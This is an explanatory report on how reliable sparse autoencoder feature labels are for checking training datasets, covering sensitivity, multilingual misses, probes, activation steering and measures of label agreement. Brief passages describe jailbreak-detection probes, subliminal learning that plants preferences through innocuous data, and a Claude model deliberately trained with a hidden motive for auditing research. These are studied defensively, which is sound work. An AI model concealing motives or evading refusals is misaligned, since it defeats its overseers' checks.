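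Most features did well. In the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94. But in a larger SAE, of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (just under 2%) with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. If a concept is present in 10% of documents and each document gives the feature only one chance to fire, a feature with a sensitivity of 0.2 could detect the concept in only about 2% of documents.

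Tian and colleagues also checked whether the new texts resembled the originals. Annotators, including at least one of the authors, compared each text with a feature's known examples without knowing where the text came from. They judged 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated.

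The true results may be worse, because the study excluded features that fired rarely or that stopped firing when the researchers shortened the passage. In the SAEs with a million features, these exclusions removed 79% of the features sampled. The rest averaged between 0.85 and 0.87, lower than in the smaller SAEs, and wider SAEs also did worse in the other designs the researchers tested. A small SAE lacks features for many concepts, but a larger one chosen to fill those gaps may have features that miss more of the relevant text.

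### The same sentence in two scripts

Serbian allows a cleaner test of whether a feature tracks meaning, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Karne took 300 sentences with professional translations into Russian and Serbian, had a language model paraphrase them, and had native speakers check the paraphrases. A reader model, Gemma-3-27B, then processed every version. For each text, Karne recorded the set of features active on the last token. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two such sets, $A$ and $B$:

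$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share no script or wording, but their active features overlapped by 0.39 on average across the model's layers, with a peak of 0.57. The average for unrelated sentences was 0.13. If each text has 15 active features, the pair shares about eight on average and eleven at the peak, while unrelated sentences share three or four. Many of the features therefore seem to respond to meaning.

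The labels were less reliable. Karne selected features that fired on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase and whose Neuronpedia labels described content rather than spelling or grammar. If such a label is right, the feature should also fire on other versions of the same sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the feature did not fire.

| Version of the sentence | Misses at layer 16 | Misses at layer 53 |
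|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian in Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian in Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average for Serbian was 30.1%, about four times the figure for English. Part of this gap arises because Karne chose features that already worked in English and Russian. That choice disadvantages both Serbian scripts equally, so comparing them is fairer. At layer 53, features missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one, and labels from a second language model gave almost the same ratio. The order of the results matches how common each form probably is in training text. English accounts for 40–45% of the pages in a large public web archive, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and most Serbian text online uses Latin letters.

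The consequences are clearest for a dataset in several languages. Suppose 60% of a company's English replies contain an apology, and so do 60% of its replies in Serbian Cyrillic. With the miss rates from layer 53, the apology feature would fire in 56% of the English replies and 39% of the Serbian ones, and staff might conclude that their Serbian colleagues were less polite. The gap in a real dataset check would probably be smaller, because the check would cover every token, whereas Karne looked only at the last. A feature that doesn't fire on the last token may have fired earlier in the sentence.

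### Whether the label or the feature is at fault

A wrong label can be rewritten, but a feature that fires on unrelated things will never have a good one. DECODE is a visual tool that Kim and colleagues built to help people tell these cases apart. For each of 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9b, it displays 20 passages from across the feature's range, along with labels from three language models and three automated scores for each label. Experts sort some of the features into five categories, and a classifier trained on their decisions sorts the rest. Three researchers with experience of interpretability each spent about two hours on this, with the following results:

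| Category | What it means | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels describe what the passages share | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared pattern of spelling or word form | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, field or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | The passages share no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
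| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide a concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

These totals suggest that only about half of the features have good labels, but the totals are very rough. The experts categorised 88, 85 and 106 features by hand, and the classifier did the rest. To check the results, one of the study's authors categorised 233 features more slowly, with help from a language model. Kim and colleagues compared these decisions with the original ones using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. The experts' decisions scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's between 0.23 and 0.29.

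The decisions made by hand are better evidence of whether the SAE or the label is at fault. The experts judged a feature faulty 137 times. In 117 cases they chose noisy activation or incoherent splitting, which are problems with the SAE, and in the other 20 they blamed the label. The software had steered them partly towards features that were hard to classify, so the proportion may differ in the SAE as a whole. Still, these results suggest that better labels would leave many of the faults in place. They probably wouldn't fix the company's "transitions in formal text" feature, for example.

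Automated scores are a poor way to find such features. When Kim and colleagues sorted the features by score alone, they identified 10% of the noisy ones in the reference set and accepted 58% as well-explained. The experts' sessions, including the classifier's share, identified between 67% and 87%. (How closely human and automated labels agree in general is a separate question, covered later.)

People can make the opposite mistake if they read the label first. One expert read the language models' descriptions before the passages and struggled to find the pattern they described, "missing". On a second look, the expert found phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the label. The same expert reversed two other decisions in this way. Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to interpret evidence in line with the first suggestion. The two experts who read the passages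 first didn't show it. Staff who check a dataset would do better to read a feature's documents and write their own description before seeing the label.

### Relabelling and automated testing

Supporters of feature-based checks can reply that bad labels are a reason to write better ones. The simplest fix is to relabel the important features using passages from the dataset under study. A label based on an undertaker's documents would mention coffins, and one based on a photography course would mention camera settings. For multilingual data, Karne suggests giving the labelling model examples in several languages and flagging features that fire inconsistently on equivalent texts, but has not tested either idea.

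Relabelling corrects descriptions that don't suit the new material. The new label still needs a test on documents that the labelling model wasn't given. It may also be wrong for the control dataset, where the "coff" feature might fire mostly on coffee. Giving the model passages from both datasets would help with this. But the model still works from passages on which the feature fired, so relabelling won't reveal the apologies that an apology feature misses. It also won't produce a meaningful label for a noisy feature.

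Han and colleagues go further by having a language model test its own labels. In their system, SAGE, GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four explanations. It writes a test sentence for each, and the system runs the sentence through the reader model to see whether the feature activates. Depending on the result, GPT-5 accepts the explanation, rejects it, refines it or tries a different test sentence. After several rounds, it combines the accepted explanations into a final description, which can list more than one meaning. This process changed the "n't" label to "can't".

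SAGE's labels did better than Neuronpedia's in two tests on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. In the first test, a language model wrote sentences from each label, and a sentence succeeded if it made the feature fire at half its maximum strength or more. Averaged over the twelve layers, the success rate was 0.30 with Neuronpedia's labels and 0.59 with SAGE's. In the second, a model used each label to predict how strongly the feature would fire on held-out text. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.64 with Neuronpedia's labels and 0.71 with SAGE's. The improvement was therefore much larger for producing text that activates a feature than for predicting its behaviour on existing text, and a dataset check depends more on prediction.

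SAGE deals well with labels that are too broad and with features that have several meanings, provided that the initial passages or test sentences reveal the other meanings. It could still miss a meaning that appears only in weak activations. Because it studies features one at a time, it could also describe the "sta" feature accurately without finding the feature that fires on "state". It also uses many tokens. Each round used about 26,500, so one round for each of 200 shortlisted features would take 5.3 million, more than Jiang and colleagues used for their whole comparison of recent chatbots.

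Testing can also narrow a label to exclude what a feature misses, but only if the misses follow a pattern. For example, "fires on 'can't' but not on 'won't'" is a usable description. Many of the texts that Tian and colleagues' features missed looked the same to annotators as the texts they fired on, and no wording could separate the two. Someone who needs to find every instance of such a concept has to combine several features or use a different kind of detector.

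## The view that a dataset can be judged without feature labels

Labels can introduce errors when a language model writes them and again when staff match them to the list of intended concepts, so people who hold this view would not use them. If the company in the invented example wants to know whether its replies apologise, staff can mark some replies as apologetic, then look for whatever in the reader model's activations separates these from the rest.

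A feature's label can leave out something the feature detects well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for the SAE feature that best separated positive from negative examples in a task about Italy. The best feature had an AUC of 0.989, which means that a randomly chosen positive example would score higher than a randomly chosen negative one 98.9% of the time. Its automated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone searching the labels for Italy would have missed it.

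Having a language model read the data is one way to avoid feature labels. The other methods work with activations.

### Matching features to annotated examples

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, worked with images, for which large annotated collections already exist. In one collection, people had marked photographs of birds for 312 attributes, such as a striped belly. The researchers trained SAEs on the activations of two vision models. For each feature and attribute, they then compared the images on which the feature fires with the images people had marked as having the attribute.

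The comparison uses precision $P$, the share of the images activating the feature that have the attribute, and recall $R$, the share of the images with the attribute that activate the feature. These combine into one score:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, precision and recall count equally. A smaller $\beta$ gives more weight to precision.

Choosing the single best feature works poorly if the SAE has split the concept, so Klotz and colleagues assemble a group of features one at a time. The same procedure would work on text. Suppose the company's staff annotate 100 replies and find that 50 apologise. Three features look promising:

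| Feature | Replies it fires on | Apologies among them | $F_1$ | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 30 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 4,067 | 16 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 20,951 | 80 | 50 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Staff who went by $F_1$ would choose feature 20,951, which may respond to politeness in general. It already covers every apology, so adding features can't raise the score above 0.77. If they used $F_{0.5}$ instead, they would choose feature 118, which fires only on apologies. They would then set aside the 30 apologies it covers and look for the best match to the remaining 20. Feature 4,067 would come next if the 15 apologies that activate it are all among those 20. Counting a reply as an apology when either feature fires would then give an $F_1$ of 0.94. The procedure stops when another feature would no longer raise this score. In the experiments on images, groups of up to three features matched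 the annotations better than single features for every type of SAE, and $F_{0.5}$ was usually the best way to choose them.

A good match can still be a coincidence. If most of the company's apologies come with an order number, a feature for order numbers will match them fairly well. To rule this out, Klotz and colleagues had an image-editing model change one attribute of a bird, for example from a solid to a spotted breast, while keeping its pose and background. They kept 2,933 such pairs. For each pair, the features matched to the added attribute score +1 if the group starts firing, −1 if it stops and 0 if nothing changes. The features matched to the removed attribute get a score in the same way. The researchers average both over all pairs and subtract:

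$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{add} - \Delta_{rem}.$$

A perfect result on the birds would be 2, and untrained SAEs scored close to zero. For one SAE design, larger versions matched the annotations better but did much worse on the edited pairs. With more features to choose from, it is easier to find some that fit the annotations for the wrong reason. The largest SAE in the study had 4,096 features, and the text SAE that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536, so the risk may be greater with theirs. The company should therefore test its chosen group on annotated replies that it didn't use to make the choice, and on pairs of replies that differ only in the apology. Such pairs are much easier to produce than edited photographs.

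### Training a probe for each concept

Klotz and colleagues also trained probes on the annotated images, and every SAE fell well short of them. This raises the question of why anyone with annotated examples would use SAE features at all. A probe needs only the activation vector $z$:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b).$$

Training on the annotated examples sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the concept is present. The company could train a probe on a few hundred replies labeled for whether they contain an apology, then run it on the rest.

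Kantamneni and colleagues made the most thorough comparison on text. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and used Gemma-2-9B's activations on the last token of each text. They trained SAE probes on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus SAE probes, and compared the two choices on new examples. This measures what someone would gain by having SAE probes available.

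Adding SAE probes made the average result slightly worse when data was plentiful and balanced. On average, features didn't help more when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some training answers were wrong, although the researchers had expected them to. SAE probes also tended to generalise worse to altered text. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test sentences into French.

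A dataset check normally uses every token, and SAE features work better that way than with the last token alone. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each feature's maximum activation over the whole text, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2% when the SAE probes used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token.

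Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern when detecting harmful requests. The team trained probes on requests that included some kinds of jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's refusals) and tested them on other kinds. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. Probes using five or more SAE features did almost as well on the familiar kinds but worse on the new ones. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less able to learn accidental patterns. It concluded that current SAEs don't find the concepts needed for this task, but acknowledged that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept.

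Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with this interpretation. He argued that even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's activations into understandable features might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few concepts, not whether the features are real. The DeepMind side replied that such a clear gap still suggests that the SAEs failed to find the right concepts, and that detecting harmful intent matters in practice.

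Marks has a point about what the experiments can show about SAEs, but the company only needs to find the apologies in its dataset. For a concept that people can annotate, the evidence favours probes. A probe is also based on the company's own definition of an apology, which may differ slightly from what the nearest SAE feature responds to.

Probes can have misleading names too. In one task, Kantamneni and colleagues tried to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. An SAE feature with an AUC of 0.82 fired mainly on punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts in the collection more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. An ordinary probe had learned much the same thing, and it responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text. Calling it a detector of AI writing would have been as wrong as many automated labels. A probe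 therefore needs testing on text from another source.

### Adding the dataset to the model's activations

Some datasets change a model in ways that no annotator could label. In subliminal learning, for example, a model prompted to love pandas writes lists of numbers, and another model trained on those lists develops a stronger preference for pandas, even though the lists never mention them. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict such effects without any training. Its method, Manipulating Data Features (MDF), doesn't use SAE features, despite the name.

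They run each of the dataset's $n$ examples through the model they plan to fine-tune and record the activations on the last token, $z_i^{(l)}$, at every layer $l$. Averaging these gives one vector per layer, which they add to the model's activations while it answers a test question:

$$m^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^{(l)}, \qquad \tilde z^{(l)} = z^{(l)} + \alpha\, m^{(l)}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. The test questions ask for the model's favourite animal, leader or place, and the prediction is the share of answers that name the target. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B on four datasets, each designed to create one preference.

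| Target | Before training | MDF's prediction | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK are close. The prediction for Reagan has the right direction but misses most of the effect, and the one for New York is badly wrong. All four predictions are increases, so these results don't show that MDF can predict a decrease. But a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in any of the datasets, even though the researchers had told GPT-4o about subliminal learning.

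Wang and colleagues also predicted how often the model would give unsafe answers to 200 adversarial prompts after training on four other datasets. The rate was 40.75% before training and rose in every case, as predicted. But MDF predicted higher rates for the two sets of general instructions than for the two sets of programming examples, and the reverse happened, so a developer who used it to pick the safest of these datasets would have chosen wrongly.

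The way the researchers chose $\alpha$ makes the successes harder to judge. They tried values from 0 to 8, and say in one place that they took the value with the best result and in another that they took the highest value at which the model still wrote coherently. They also set a prediction to zero if it differed too little from the original rate. A stricter test would fix these choices in advance. However, MDF took 449 seconds on one processor for the panda dataset, compared with 2,519 for training, so a developer could use it to decide which datasets are worth a trial run.

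### Describing each activation afresh

Other researchers describe single neurons instead of SAE features. In October 2026 Goodfire claimed that most single neurons can be understood. GPT-4's neuron descriptions scored poorly, which is a reason for caution. Even if Goodfire is right, someone would still have to label the neurons and test the labels.

Anthropic's method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), has no stored labels. It trains copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn an activation vector into a few short passages of text, and another learns to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation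 in the activations. Unlike an SAE label, each description is newly written for a single token in a single text.

The method helped Anthropic trace an odd behaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to its training data. The model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation it replied in Russian, and the method's descriptions referred to Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, each with a different language, and found the same early references to the language of the reply. They suspected that the fine-tuning data contained prompts translated into English alongside responses left in the original language, and they found examples of this when they looked.

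This investigation started from a trained model that was already misbehaving. Using the method to check a dataset before training would take many tokens, because each description uses about 500. If the company's 2,000 replies average 60 tokens, describing every token would take 60 million tokens, about 17 times as many as Jiang and colleagues' SAE method used to compare recent chatbots. Describing one token per reply would take only a million, but could miss a lot.

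The descriptions also contain false statements. One description of a prompt about a rhyming couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. Anthropic worries most about false claims concerning a model's reasoning, which are hard to check. Someone examining a dataset can check most claims against the text.

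Anthropic also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. An automated investigator without access to the training data identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new method and in under 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. But when the investigator could search the pretraining documents, including those that had planted the idea, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that searching alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing. The test with search is closer to Anthropic's own situation, since the company has its training data, although the investigator still had to think of the right search terms.

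### Concepts that nobody named

Supporters of feature labels can reply that annotations and probes only detect what someone has already named. The company could measure both intended concepts better with a probe for apologies and a word count for brevity than with SAE labels. But it would not discover that some of its replies end with "God bless", because nobody would have thought to annotate religious language. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't match a concept missing from the annotations. MDF has a similar limit, since its panda prediction depends on someone asking about favourite animals. A program that checked whether each response was in the same language as its prompt could have found Anthropic's faulty examples, but only if someone had thought to run it.

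The DeepMind team had become less enthusiastic about SAEs but still found them useful for this kind of discovery. Using SAE probes, it quickly found accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team thought it could probably have found these without SAEs, given more time.

A probe can also sometimes reveal something unexpected. The company could train one to tell its replies from the control replies, without naming any concept, and read the highest-scoring replies. Kantamneni and colleagues' probe for AI writing exposed the punctuation problem in roughly this way. However, a single probe combines all the differences into one score. Apologies and brevity would probably dominate that score, and the religious replies might rank low. Kantamneni and colleagues note that SAE features have the advantage of separating such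 differences.

Staff could also rank the SAE features without their labels and read the replies that activate each one. They would find "God bless" this way, and a wrong label could not mislead them. But reading 50 replies for each of 200 features means 10,000 readings, five times the number of replies in the dataset. Even imperfect labels would help them decide which features to check first.

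## How agreement between automated and human labels is measured

A claim that automated labels agree with human ones can mean several things. Researchers may check whether the two labels mean the same thing. They may also compare decisions, such as whether a model and a person both accept a feature as interpretable, or test which label better predicts where the feature fires. A label can do well on one measure and badly on another.

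In the invented company's data, the automated label for one feature is "religious language". Suppose a staff member who has read the replies instead labels it "'God bless' at the end of a message". The two labels differ in wording and breadth, but with either one, staff would find the same replies and decide that the concept is unintended.

### Comparing the wording

The cheapest way to measure semantic overlap is to turn each label into an embedding and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

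$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It is fast enough to calculate for every feature in an SAE, but it can be misleading. Embedding models tend to place texts about the same subject close together, and opposites usually share a subject. "Agreeing to a harmful request" and "refusing a harmful request" would probably get a high cosine, although confusing them would be one of the most serious mistakes when checking safety data.

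Cosine similarity also doesn't show whether an automated label is too broad or too narrow, because the cosine between "pets" and "animals" is the same whichever label came from the model. If a feature fires only on pets but is labeled "animals", staff could take a low count as evidence that the data contain few wild animals. If it fires on all animals but is labeled "pets", they could think that a set of articles about wolves is about dogs.

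A cosine also means little without a baseline. Two unrelated labels can score well above zero, partly because labels share a style and often begin with phrases such as "references to". To find the baseline, researchers can pair each human label with the automated label of a random feature. Suppose the true pairs average 0.70 and the random pairs 0.55. The labels have then covered a third of the distance between unrelated and identical:

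$$\frac{0.70-0.55}{1-0.55}\approx 0.33.$$

Another embedding model might give 0.45 and 0.15 for the same labels. The adjusted result, 0.35, is almost the same as before, even though the first number is much lower. Movva and colleagues used randomly chosen inactive features in the same way when they compared labels with annotators' explanations. However, random pairs are an easy standard to beat, because even a poor label for a coffee feature will be closer to "coffee" than a label about tax law. Pairing labels from features that fire on the same documents gives a harder test.

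A language model can also judge whether two labels mean the same thing, and it can recognise opposites if the prompt asks about them. On the scale Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5, a score of 0.5 could mean that a label was too broad, too narrow or on a related subject. Separate categories for these cases would be more useful to someone deciding what to do with the label. People can rate a sample on the same scale to check the model's judgements.

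None of these methods shows that either label is right. If a person and a model both saw only the strongest examples of the "coff" feature, they might both conclude that it is about coffee. Two labels can also disagree when each is partly right. For the feature that fires on "amnesty" and "Armstrong", one labeller might write about pardons and the other about an astronaut.

### Comparing decisions

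Yes-or-no decisions are easier to score than wording, but the choice of measure can change the result a great deal. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) tested 723 candidate SAE features to find ones that control personality traits in a language model. They strengthened or weakened each feature while the model answered questions. A second model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, judged whether the answers were coherent and changed clearly in line with the trait. Three psychologists judged the same candidates independently, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

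These decisions concern a feature's effect on a model's output, not the wording of its label, but agreement is calculated the same way. The model kept 286 candidates and the psychologists kept 138, with 103 in common. That leaves 183 kept only by the model and 35 kept only by the psychologists.

| | Psychologists kept | Psychologists rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model kept | 103 | 183 | 286 |
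| Model rejected | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

Zhang and colleagues report an overlap of 74.64% (103 out of 138). This is the model's recall if the psychologists' consensus counts as correct. Agreement looks weaker on other measures. In the formulas below, $a$ is the number that both kept (103), $b$ the number that only the model kept (183), $c$ the number that only the psychologists kept (35), $d$ the number that both rejected (402), and $n$ the total.

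| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | $a/(a+c)$ | 74.6% |
| Precision | $a/(a+b)$ | 36.0% |
| Jaccard overlap | $a/(a+b+c)$ | 0.32 |
| Percentage agreement | $p_o=(a+d)/n$ | 69.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | $(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$ | 0.31 |

The recall is high partly because the model kept so many candidates. If it had kept all 723, its recall would have been 100% and its precision 19%. Precision matters more for someone who plans to use the features the model keeps, and the psychologists rejected nearly two thirds of those features.

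Percentage agreement has a different weakness. A judge that rejected every candidate would agree with the psychologists on 585 of the 723, or 81%, which is better than the model's 70%. Cohen's kappa deals with this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$. The model kept 39.6% of the candidates and the psychologists 19.1%. If their decisions had been unrelated, they would still have agreed on more than half:

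$$p_e=\frac{286}{723}\cdot\frac{138}{723}+\frac{437}{723}\cdot\frac{585}{723}\approx 0.565, \qquad \kappa=\frac{0.698-0.565}{1-0.565}\approx 0.31.$$

The model therefore achieved about 31% of the possible improvement over chance, while a judge that rejected everything would have a kappa of zero. Part of the shortfall comes from the model's leniency, despite instructions to be conservative and reject a feature if unsure. Even if its 286 candidates had included all 138 that the psychologists kept, kappa would have been only 0.53.

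Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model is a useful assistant but people are still needed for precision. In their final procedure, a psychologist checks the model's decisions and refers uncertain cases to a panel of three. The counts support this approach if the psychologist also checks some of the features the model rejected. Otherwise, it would lose valid features like the 35 that the model missed.

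Kappa depends on how common each answer is in the sample. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.83 between a language model and a rule that classifies features by three numerical thresholds. Each sample contained 1,000 features that passed all three thresholds and 1,000 that failed all three. With this even split, a kappa of 0.83 corresponds to 91.5% agreement. If only 5% of the features had passed and the model were 91.5% accurate on both groups, agreement would still be 91.5%, but kappa would fall to 0.48. The samples left out features that passed only one or two thresholds, which are probably the hardest to classify.

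The paper describes its result as substantial to near-perfect on the Landis–Koch scale, a common set of verbal grades for kappa. On the same scale, the 0.31 in the personality study would be "fair". These grades don't account for how researchers chose the sample, so they are a poor substitute for the table of counts.

### How much a small sample can show

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built a system that describes what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. In one example, a feature activates on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". A language model scores the description of the connection from 1 to 5, and a score of at least 4 passes. Two researchers rated 40 of these descriptions without seeing the model's scores or each other's ratings.

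The model's scores had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the two researchers' ratings. A correlation doesn't show whether two judges use the same standard. If a model rated every description one point higher than a person did, the correlation would be perfect, but the model would pass more descriptions. So Liu and colleagues also compared which descriptions the model and the researchers passed. The model agreed with one researcher on 38 of the 40 features and with the other on 37.

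The first result is 95%, but another 40 features could have given a different figure. If $\hat p$ is the observed share and $n$ the number of features, the Wilson formula gives a range for the true share:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The 95% confidence interval ($z=1.96$) is roughly 84% to 99% for agreement on 38 of 40 features, and 80% to 97% for 37 of 40. The difference between the two researchers is therefore too small to be meaningful. Agreement on 380 of 400 features would give a narrower interval, 92% to 97%.

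These ranges treat the 40 features as a simple random sample, although Liu and colleagues used a stratified one. They also account only for variation in which features were chosen, not in who rated them, and two other researchers might have applied a different standard. A second language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, agreed with the first on 80.4% of such pass decisions in a larger set of features. Agreement with people was higher, which may be partly because of which 40 features they rated.

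### How far people agree with each other

Human labels vary, so a model's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well the people agree with each other. In the personality study, the three psychologists had an overall Fleiss' kappa, a version that allows for more than two judges, of 0.74 before their discussion. By trait, it ranged from 0.63 for conscientiousness to 0.87 for agreeableness. The model's kappa with their consensus was 0.31, so the difficulty of the task can't explain most of its disagreement with them.

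Agreement between people is often described as a ceiling for the model, but this isn't quite right. Suppose two people each make the correct decision on 90% of features and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on

$$0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$$

of the features. A model that agrees with each of them 82% of the time is doing about as well as another person would, while a perfect model would agree with each of them 90% of the time. Comparing the model with a consensus can raise its agreement further, because discussion removes some individual mistakes. The fairest test is to leave out one person at a time and see whether the model or that person agrees better with the others.

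People may also disagree because a feature has no clear meaning, as with the company's "transitions in formal text". For such a feature, a mismatch between one person's label and the model's doesn't show that the model made a mistake.

### When people have already seen the model's answer

People can agree closely because of anchoring, which affected the expert in Kim and colleagues' study who read the automated labels before the passages. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) sorted SAE features into categories such as positive behaviours and temporal markers. GPT-4o first suggested categories based on the passages and tokens that activated each feature most strongly. Two experts then assigned categories independently, using both this evidence and the suggestions. They agreed on 84.2% of the features, with a kappa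 of 0.79, and a third expert resolved their disagreements.

Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often each expert uses each category, but not the agreement that arises because both experts read the same suggestion. If both had accepted GPT-4o's suggestions without much thought for half of the features, they would have needed to agree on only 68% of the rest to reach 84.2%. The result doesn't show that this happened, and the suggestions may have been good. But a kappa of 0.79 is weaker evidence than it would be if the experts had worked from the passages alone.

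It also measures the experts' agreement with each other, so it doesn't show how often they overruled GPT-4o. Anyone who used the final categories as human labels to test GPT-4o would partly be comparing the model with itself. The 723 decisions in the personality study avoid this problem because the psychologists and the model judged the candidates independently. The study's final procedure still has the problem, because the psychologist checks decisions the model has already made.

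Researchers could measure the effect by hiding the suggestions for a random half of the features and comparing the results for the two halves. They could also attach a few suggestions to the wrong features. If the experts accepted many of these, their agreement on the others would be less trustworthy.

### Predicting where a feature fires

Researchers can also compare labels by the predictions they allow. They give a judge, usually a language model, each label in turn with some held-out text, and ask it to predict where the feature fires. They then compare both sets of predictions with the real activations. The result doesn't depend on whether the labels use similar words or whether people find them convincing.

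Paulo and colleagues describe several versions of this test. They illustrate them with a label about American football positions, particularly the tight end.

| Method | What the judge does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Picks the passages in which the feature fires | Correct decisions about whole passages |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature fires | Correct decisions about marked tokens |
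| Simulation | Predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token | Correlation between predicted and real activations |
| Surprisal | Calculates how much more probable a passage becomes after reading the label | How well this separates firing from non-firing passages |
| Embedding | Compares the embedding of the label with that of each passage | How well this separates firing from non-firing passages |

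In one fuzzing example, the marked token is "about" in a sentence on offensive line coaches. The sentence concerns football positions, but the wrong word is marked, so the judge should reject the example. A label can do well on detection and badly on fuzzing if it describes the subject of the passages but not the words the feature fires on. Detection is the more relevant test for the company, which counts whole replies.

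The choice of test affects which labels score highest. Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between fuzzing and detection scores across 600 features. Simulation scores correlated at 0.70 with fuzzing, 0.44 with detection and 0.20 with surprisal. Human labels that score higher than automated ones in simulation may not do so in detection.

Surprisal comes closest to a forced choice between two labels. For a passage $x$, a label $z$ and a fixed generic label $\tilde z$, the judge calculates

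$$\log p(x\mid z)-\log p(x\mid\tilde z).$$

Researchers could replace the generic label with a human one, so that a positive result favours the automated label and a negative result favours the human label. Alternatively, they could show a judge both labels in random order and ask which better fits a passage where the feature fires. This forced choice can reveal small differences, but one label wins even if both are bad, so it is worth running detection as well. The forced choice also needs passages where the feature does not fire, because otherwise a very broad label has an advantage.

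Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, demonstrate this with six pictures of animals: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron fires only on the dogs and the cat, so the correct label is "pet". Four possible labels get these scores:

| Label | Recall | Precision | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
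| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the share of the activating pictures that fit the label, and gives "animal" full marks. Precision is the share of the pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron, and gives "dog" and "cat" full marks. Only the Jaccard overlap picks out "pet". (Klotz and colleagues treated the human annotations as correct and the feature as the prediction, so their "precision" is what Oikarinen and colleagues call "recall".)

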